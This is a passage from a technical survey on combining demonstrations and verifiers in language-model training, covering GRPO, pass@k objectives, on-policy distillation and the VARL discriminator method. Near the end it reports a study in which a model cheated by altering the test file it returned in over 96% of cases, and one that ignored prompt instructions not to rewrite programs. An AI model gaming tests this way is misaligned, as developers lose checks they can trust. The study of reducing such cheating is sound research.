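Formal proofs suit this question because Lean rules out lucky guesses and a prover can make hundreds of attempts. He et al. trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, using 32 attempts at each. The trained prover did much better than the starting model when given up to 16 attempts, but worse when given a large number.

To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs in each group by their probability under the starting model. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs, but almost never that of the least probable ones. This matters because gains at $N$ attempts come mostly from problems with a success rate near $1/N$. Increasing a success rate of 1 in 512 by a fifth raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%, while the same relative gain on a problem the model solves half the time adds almost nothing.

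GRPO's formula gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage, so He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes some correct proofs to be favored over others. The softmax example suggests that shared steps may also contribute. A proof that shares steps with many other correct proofs becomes more likely when they are rewarded, while an unusual proof gains mainly from its own rewards.

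Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for common proofs:

$$r_i=R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right),$$

where $R$ is Lean's verdict, $G$ is the group size, $\beta=0.25$, and the most probable answer has rank 0. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, one the most probable of the group and the other the least probable. Their rewards are 0.75 and about 0.97, which give advantages of 1.42 and 2.00 instead of 1.73 each. A wrong proof still earns nothing, however unusual it is.

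Taking two update steps on each batch of proofs instead of one also helps. GRPO limits how far a batch can move a proof's probability, so once the common proofs reach the limit, the next step acts on the rare ones. During one pass over the 9,600 theorems, the untrained prover solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with both changes solved 8,065. The improved version also had a stronger KL penalty, which on its own stopped the decline at many attempts but brought little improvement. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, though theirs was a hundred times weaker and their task was different.

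In a larger run, the new method proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, up from 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's own version, trained with GRPO but without the unlikeliness reward, proved 87.5% and did slightly better than the new method on MiniF2F. So GRPO doesn't always hurt performance at 128 attempts, and the advantage of rewarding rare proofs is clearest in the smaller experiments where everything else was similar.

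### Training for more than one attempt

A developer who cares about pass@k can make it the training objective. For one question with success rate $p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p .$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. With $k=256$, the weight is about 198 for a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time, 20 at 1%, and practically zero at 12.5%. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops on those the model sometimes solves. A second method earns no extra reward. In the three-answer example, the gradients of 0.18 and 0.03 shrink by the same factor, so the rare answer survives longer only because training on that question slows down.

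Chen and colleagues based a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) on this weight. BBG estimates the weight from the number of successes in eight rollouts and skips problems whose weight is too small. Problems with no successes get the largest weight, and BBG penalizes their wrong answers, whereas GRPO learns nothing when every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues combined BBG with an existing technique that reduces the reward for correct answers.

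| Test | Starting model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems, since the competition has only 30. On another benchmark, OlympiadBench, BBG only matched the starting model's pass@256 of 78.5%. Stopping training earlier is a simpler way to get much of this benefit. With the reduced reward for correct answers but without BBG, training for five passes over the data instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, but lowered pass@1 by about two points.

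Penalizing wrong answers may help preserve variety. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments by Zhu and others in which only penalizing wrong answers improved pass@k at every $k$, while only rewarding correct ones reduced diversity. With exact gradients, the two methods would change the scores in the three-answer example identically, so the difference probably comes from sampling. If a group of sampled answers misses the rare correct one, rewarding the common correct answer lowers the rare answer's score, while penalizing the wrong answer raises it.

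### Demonstrations for a learner with several attempts

Allowing several attempts also makes learning from demonstrations easier in theory. In the setting of Joshi and colleagues, the learner has a list of possible rules for which answers are correct, and it may now give $k$ answers to each question. It makes a mistake only if all of them are wrong. It still gets one demonstration and no feedback on whether its answers are correct.

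As before, the learner first picks the answer with the highest total weight of rules that accept it. For each further answer, it counts only the rules that accept none of the earlier answers, so that together the answers cover as many rules as possible. After seeing the demonstration, it removes every rule that rejects it, and multiplies by $k+1$ the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstration but none of the learner's own answers.

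Let $g$ be the total weight of the rules in that last group before the update. At every pick, the learner could have chosen the demonstrated answer, which would have covered at least $g$ of new weight. Each of its $k$ actual choices must therefore cover at least $g$ from rules that reject the demonstration. The demonstration removes at least $kg$ in total, which is exactly what the update adds, so the total weight never grows. If the demonstrations are always correct, the true rule's weight is $(k+1)^M$ after $M$ mistakes, and so

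$$M\le\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\log(k+1)}.$$

With a million rules, the limit is 19 mistakes with one answer, 9 with three answers and 3 with 99. Joshi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in general. The number of demonstrations needed falls similarly as the number of answers grows.

The gain is larger when the demonstrator makes mistakes. In the earlier two-answer example from Chakraborty and Ma, where the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner with one attempt needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner with two attempts needs no demonstrations, because it can give both answers, $a$ and $b$, and always include the right one.

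With more questions and rules, the learner does need demonstrations, but Chakraborty and Ma prove that two attempts are enough to change the order from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ for any demonstrator, however bad. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most

$$\frac{3\log|\mathcal R|}{m\log k}+\frac{3\log(1/\delta)+1}{m}.$$

For a million rules, $\delta=0.05$ and a shortfall of 1%, this gives about 7,000 demonstrations with two attempts and 2,500 with sixteen. The learner multiplies a rule's weight by $1+k/4$ if only the demonstration satisfies it and by $3/4$ if only the learner's answers do, instead of removing rules. If one policy must do well under every rule on the list at once, the factor $\log k$ can disappear, but the order $1/\varepsilon$ remains.

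These results compare the learner's best answer out of $k$ with the demonstrator's single answer, so part of the gain comes from the easier test. The learner also chooses its answers together, whereas a language model usually samples each attempt independently. In the example, a model that gives $a$ and $b$ equally often would repeat itself half the time, so two attempts would succeed 75% of the time instead of always. That is still higher than the demonstrator's 52%, but Chakraborty and Ma leave the general case of independent samples open.

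### When is one good answer enough?

Even when users can check every attempt, the value of variety depends on how many attempts they make. In Yang's test, DeepScaleR was reliably better than its starting model for up to 10 attempts and reliably worse for 61 or more. For users who can't check attempts, DeepScaleR is clearly the better choice.

Variety also matters if the model will go through more outcome-based training, because once the model always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, it produces no correct solutions to reward. Yang tried to help the trained model solve such problems by giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the starting model, but it still failed most of them.

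Developers may not need to protect variety on every problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that easy questions benefit from concentrating probability on fewer methods, while questions at the edge of the model's ability need variety. A second method adds little to the chance of success on an easy question, but the method that works on a hard question may be one the model rarely tries.

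## How can demonstrations and a verifier be used together?

Developers combine demonstrations and verifiers in several ways, such as training with one and then the other, or merging both signals into a single reward. In one special case, SFT and outcome-based training make the same change to the model, so there is nothing to combine.

### Where the two kinds of training meet

Suppose a model samples answers to a question, a verifier accepts some of them, and the developer takes one step of SFT on the accepted ones. If $p$ is the model's success rate on the question, then

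$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[V(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;V(x,y)=1\big].$$

The left side is the policy gradient, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The last expectation is the direction of SFT on accepted answers. The two differ only by the factor $p$. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same form by simplifying GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward.

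The earlier example with three answers confirms this. Two correct answers had probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong one had 0.3. Among accepted samples, the correct answers have shares of 6/7 and 1/7, so SFT pushes the three scores by 0.257, 0.043 and −0.3. Multiplying by $p=0.7$ gives 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21, which are the policy gradients from before.

With many questions, the factor $p$, the model's success rate on a question, affects how much weight each question gets. Training on every accepted answer gives more weight to questions the model often solves, as the policy gradient does. Keeping one accepted answer per question, as Goedel-Prover did, instead follows $\nabla_\theta\log p=\nabla_\theta p/p$. This multiplies the policy gradient by 20 for a question with a 5% success rate and by 2 for one with a 50% success rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so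 in large groups its factors for the same questions are about 4.6 and 2.

The equality also requires fresh samples. After the first update, the stored answers come from an older policy, $\mu$. Since $z\ge 1+\log z$ for every positive $z$,

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}V(x,y)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[V(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

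The right side is the SFT objective on accepted answers plus a constant, so SFT on old samples maximizes a lower bound on the success rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They tighten the bound by reweighting the answers and report 66.7% on AIME 2024.

A looser bound can have the side benefit of preserving different correct answers. In the three-answer example, SFT on a large fixed sample keeps the two correct answers at their original ratio of six to one, while outcome-based training with fresh samples nearly eliminates the rarer one.

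Training a model on its own old samples can also make it worse. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes SFT of Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers. The model became worse at following instructions, even though this training should change nothing on average. The lab suggests this probably happened because each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of it.

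Filtered SFT also ignores failures. This makes no difference with exact gradients, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own answers, but it does with a sample of eight rollouts. If all eight are correct, GRPO changes nothing, while filtered SFT raises the probability of those eight and lowers that of every other answer, including correct ones that the sample missed. With old data, however, leaving out failures keeps training stable. A log-probability can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards lowering it has no maximum, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that training can then wreck the model.

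SFT on a demonstration from outside the model includes a correction that no verifier can supply. *GFT* (2026) writes SFT on a demonstration $y^*$ as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 only for an exact copy, with an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. For the earlier 400-token proof with a probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$, that weight is about $2\times10^{18}$. It compensates for the fact that the model would practically never have sampled this text.

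### SFT first, outcome-based training second

The most common combination first trains the model on demonstrations to raise its success rate, then trains it with the verifier. The difficulty is deciding when to stop the first stage. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for 2 or 32 passes, then ran the same GRPO training on both versions.

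| SFT | Mathematics, before GRPO | Mathematics, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

The version with 32 passes started ahead but finished behind. Its entropy per token had fallen to 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes, so it usually gave one token nearly all the probability. Eight rollouts from such a model tend to be alike, so fewer groups contain both successes and failures.

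The repair averages the overtrained model's parameters equally with those of the starting model, then resets a small set of neurons that contribute most to the overconfidence. Averaging raised the overall score after GRPO from 14.9 to 17.0, and the reset added another half point. The repaired model was the worst of the three before GRPO but the best overall afterwards, by a small margin.

Thirty-two passes at a constant learning rate is an extreme case. The result was less clear when Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools. The overtrained version scored 8 points lower on one test and about 4 points higher on the other.

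*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of models with more usual amounts of SFT. Models trained for eight passes over the same data scored higher after SFT than models trained for two, but visibly lower after GRPO. In one setting, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Short demonstrations were similarly misleading, because models learned quickly from them but then gained less from GRPO than models trained on solutions of mixed length.

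With the same amount of computation, two passes over half of the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Kang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@k for a large $k$ are better predictors of the final score. Pass@k makes sense as a predictor if outcome-based training mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. Within one model family, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 before outcome-based training and the best pass@10 after it.

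A weak demonstrator makes early stopping more important. If a model solves 60% of problems and the demonstrator solves 40%, long SFT pulls the model toward 40%. Later training with the verifier can reverse this, but only for methods the model still sometimes samples. Checking the demonstrations with the verifier before SFT removes wrong answers but can't add methods the demonstrator lacks.

### Easy problems for imitation, hard ones for the verifier

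Instead of using the same problems in both stages, a developer can divide them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*, do so by difficulty:

1. A language model scores each problem from 1 to 5 for how much reasoning it needs.
2. The same model writes solutions to the problems with scores of 1 to 3, and the learner trains on them with SFT.
3. The learner then trains with GRPO on the problems with scores of 4 and 5.

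The model being trained was Qwen3-4B-Base. The model that scored the problems and wrote the solutions was no larger, but it had already received further training. Because the problems covered many sciences, another language model judged the answers. The averages below cover four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, after training on the WebInstruct-Verified dataset.

| Training | Average score |
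|---|---|
| None | 27.9 |
| GRPO only | 37.6 |
| SFT only | 41.8 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the hard problems | 41.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO on random problems | 42.9 |
| SFT on easy problems, then GRPO on hard ones | 43.8 |

Using both stages matters more here than how the problems are divided between them, since choosing the GRPO problems at random scored only 0.9 points lower. The gain over SFT alone came from the harder tests, with no gain on MMLU-Pro and a small one on mathematics. After training on a second collection, the divided version scored lower than SFT alone on AIME 2025 (20.7% compared with 23.3%), though the competition has only 30 problems.

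The split was also partly by subject. Mathematics made up about 78% of the problems scored 4 and 96% of those scored 5, while the easier problems were spread over history, biology, business and other fields. Hu and colleagues think that demonstrations supply facts, such as physics formulas, that a model is unlikely to discover by trial and error. This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that mathematics is easier to check.

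Dividing the problems this way should also limit the harm from a weak demonstrator, who makes most mistakes on hard problems, because the learner never copies the demonstrator's solutions to those problems.

However, there is a case for the opposite division, with demonstrations used mainly on hard problems. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that ordinary SFT gives equal weight to examples the model has mastered and examples it can't solve. The paper's method subtracts the model's current success probability from the weight, so demonstrations count most on hard problems. A difficulty score from 1 to 5 also doesn't separate hard problems that the model sometimes solves, which suit GRPO, from those it never solves.

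### A few demonstrations during outcome-based training

Several methods add an SFT loss during outcome-based training, often on problems where every rollout failed. Their reported advantage over SFT followed by outcome-based training is doubtful. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found software bugs that had weakened the SFT runs used for comparison. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by outcome-based training beat every mixed method they tested, by 3.8 points on mathematics with a Qwen model and by 22.2 points with a Llama model. They report that fifty steps of outcome-based training after SFT were enough to beat the mixed methods on mathematics.

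Mixed methods may still be useful when demonstrations are scarce. FEST, the method of Yan and colleagues, uses about 46,000 problems with answers only and 128 randomly chosen problems with full solutions. It runs GRPO on the large set. On each of the 128 problems, it pairs the demonstration $y^+$ with the model's own rollout $y^-$ and adds the loss

$$L_E=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+-r^-)\big),\qquad r^{\pm}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)},$$

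where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. Its gradient raises the demonstration and lowers the rollout, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(r^--r^+))$.

The weight falls as the model learns. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor $\sigma(\beta(r^--r^+))$ starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.05 once the demonstration has gained 300 more units of log-probability than the rollout, a modest change for a solution thousands of tokens long. The falling weight protects the model from memorizing 128 texts that it sees hundreds of times. Yan and colleagues also set $\beta$ separately for problems the model can't solve, for wrong rollouts on problems it sometimes solves, and for correct rollouts.

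They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows results for the version of FEST that uses a GRPO loss in place of the term that lowers the probability of rollouts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no demonstrations | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, also on the 128 problems | 40.6 | 54.8 |
| GRPO plus SFT on the 128 solutions, with falling weight | 39.9 | – |
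| ReLIFT, which uses SFT where rollouts fail | 40.5 | 56.7 |
| FEST | 42.4 | 61.1 |

SFT on the 128 solutions added almost nothing by itself, even with the falling weight. The improvement appeared only when the model also trained on its own attempts at those problems. Two other random sets of 128 demonstrations gave averages of 41.3 and 41.2, so a fair estimate of the gain over plain GRPO is 1.4 to 2.6 points.

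The choice of baseline matters here too. When Yan and colleagues raised GRPO's learning rate fivefold, it performed as well as ReLIFT did with all 46,000 demonstrations. Their main comparison also leaves out SFT followed by GRPO, which did best in Limozin and colleagues' tests.

In FEST's pairs, the demonstration is always labelled the better answer. If the learner has become better than the demonstrator, the loss can lower the probability of a correct rollout in favour of a worse demonstration. The falling weight on the loss limits this harm but doesn't remove it, because the loss doesn't check which answer is better.

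### A teacher that grades every token

A stronger model can also help without writing any solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a rollout, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.47. The developer then updates the student as in reinforcement learning, with a separate advantage for each token instead of one for the whole rollout.

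Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of these grades on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest grades where the student began to take the wrong approach. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it. A verifier would have rejected the final answer without locating the mistake.

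Detailed grades can save a great deal of computation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's solutions:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Outcome-based training | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In the lab's own experiment, SFT on 400,000 examples brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised that to 70%. The lab estimates that SFT alone would have needed about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this relies on extending a trend line.

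Distillation needs a teacher that has already learned the skill, though. In another experiment, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled it into a copy of the original model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than ten steps.

The loss affects variety differently from SFT because, averaged over rollouts, the student minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, which has the two policies in the opposite order. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that this penalizes a student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for dropping some of the teacher's methods.

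In on-policy distillation, dropping a method adds a small loss. Suppose the teacher uses the earlier 60/30/10 mixture of proofs of the odd-number theorem. A student that always gives the most common proof has a loss of $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. A student that uses the proofs in the right proportions but writes nonsense 5% of the time has a loss of about 0.84 if the teacher gives that nonsense a probability of one in a billion. The first student therefore has the lower loss, whereas under SFT the second student would.

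However, *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher's grades reflect its local preferences, not whether the rollout is correct. A student that finds a valid proof in a style the teacher rarely uses gets low grades.

Distillation can undo the gains from outcome-based training when the teacher has nothing new to teach. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through outcome-based training and used the version from before that training as its teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. It fell to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

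Li and colleagues conclude that a useful teacher must have learned something the student hasn't and must reason in a similar way to the student, so a higher score alone isn't enough. Teachers that had themselves received outcome-based training helped much more than teachers that were merely larger. When the two models' styles were too different, a round of SFT on the teacher's solutions helped prepare the student.

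Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's grades become less reliable later in a rollout, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes the same decline. By then the teacher is continuing a text that it would never have written, like the driver in the earlier example who has no experience of a drifting car.

### Correct, and written the way a person would

A verifier can't express everything a programmer wants from a bug fix. A model that rewrites the whole program may pass every test and still leave its user with unfamiliar code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to supply what the tests leave out. Their method, VARL, trains a second network, the discriminator $D$, to estimate the probability that a solution came from the demonstrations and not from the model. The reward is the product

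$$R(x,y)=V(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $\phi$ selects the part of the answer to compare, such as the final code without the reasoning. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator trains alongside the model by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log D\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's answers}}\big[\log(1-D)\big].$$

The best possible discriminator scores an answer $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ is how often that kind of answer occurs among demonstrations and $\pi$ is how often the model produces it. Suppose 5% of human fixes rewrite the whole program, but 80% of the model's correct fixes do. A correct rewrite then receives a reward of about 0.06, and a correct small edit about 0.83. If the model instead never rewrote the program, a small edit would receive 0.49 and a rewrite nearly 1. The reward therefore pushes the model toward the human mixture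 of correct answers.

Damani and colleagues tested this on 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, each with a human repair. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as outcome-based training alone. Its edits closely matched the human repairs in size, while the model trained only on outcomes learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. SFT kept the edits small but barely improved accuracy.

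The discriminator can also make a bad verifier harder to exploit. In a second task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the test file along with its solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. About 10% of the demonstrations contained this kind of cheating. After SFT followed by outcome-based training, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

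Cheating began to spread early in VARL's training, then disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator could recognize it as typical of the model. Multiplying the two rewards was important because when they added them instead, a cheating answer still earned the verifier's full point.

VARL needs thousands of demonstrations, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. It also depends on choosing $\phi$ well. In an experiment with stories, a discriminator given the full text relied mostly on length, which made training erratic.

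A weaker demonstrator doesn't directly limit VARL's accuracy, because only answers that pass the verifier receive any reward. But an ideal discriminator gives almost no reward to a passing answer if no demonstrator uses its method. This helps when the method is tampering with the tests, but it also withholds reward from a proof better than any human has written. VARL also can't help when all rollouts fail, because every reward is then zero.

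### When there is no verifier

Without a verifier, a developer can try to learn a reward from the demonstrations alone. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extracts a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations and optimizes whole answers instead of single tokens. It reports better task performance and more varied answers than plain SFT. The critic in *Escaping the Verifier*, described earlier, serves a similar purpose for reasoning tasks.

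A discriminator's reward can miss correctness, which is harder to see in a text than style. Damani and colleagues also trained their bug-fixing model with the discriminator as the only reward. The model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. The discriminator alone also brought little gain on the arithmetic puzzles.

A weak demonstrator does the most harm in this setting. Suppose the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, the learner is right 80% of the time, and an ideal discriminator can tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer gets a reward of $0.6/(0.6+0.8)\approx0.43$, and a wrong one gets $0.4/(0.4+0.2)\approx0.67$. Wrong answers are more typical of the demonstrator than of the learner, so training lowers the learner's accuracy to 60%. The discriminator can reward any resemblance to the demonstrator because, unlike the rewards in Syed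 and Schapire's method, it isn't limited to combinations of known features.
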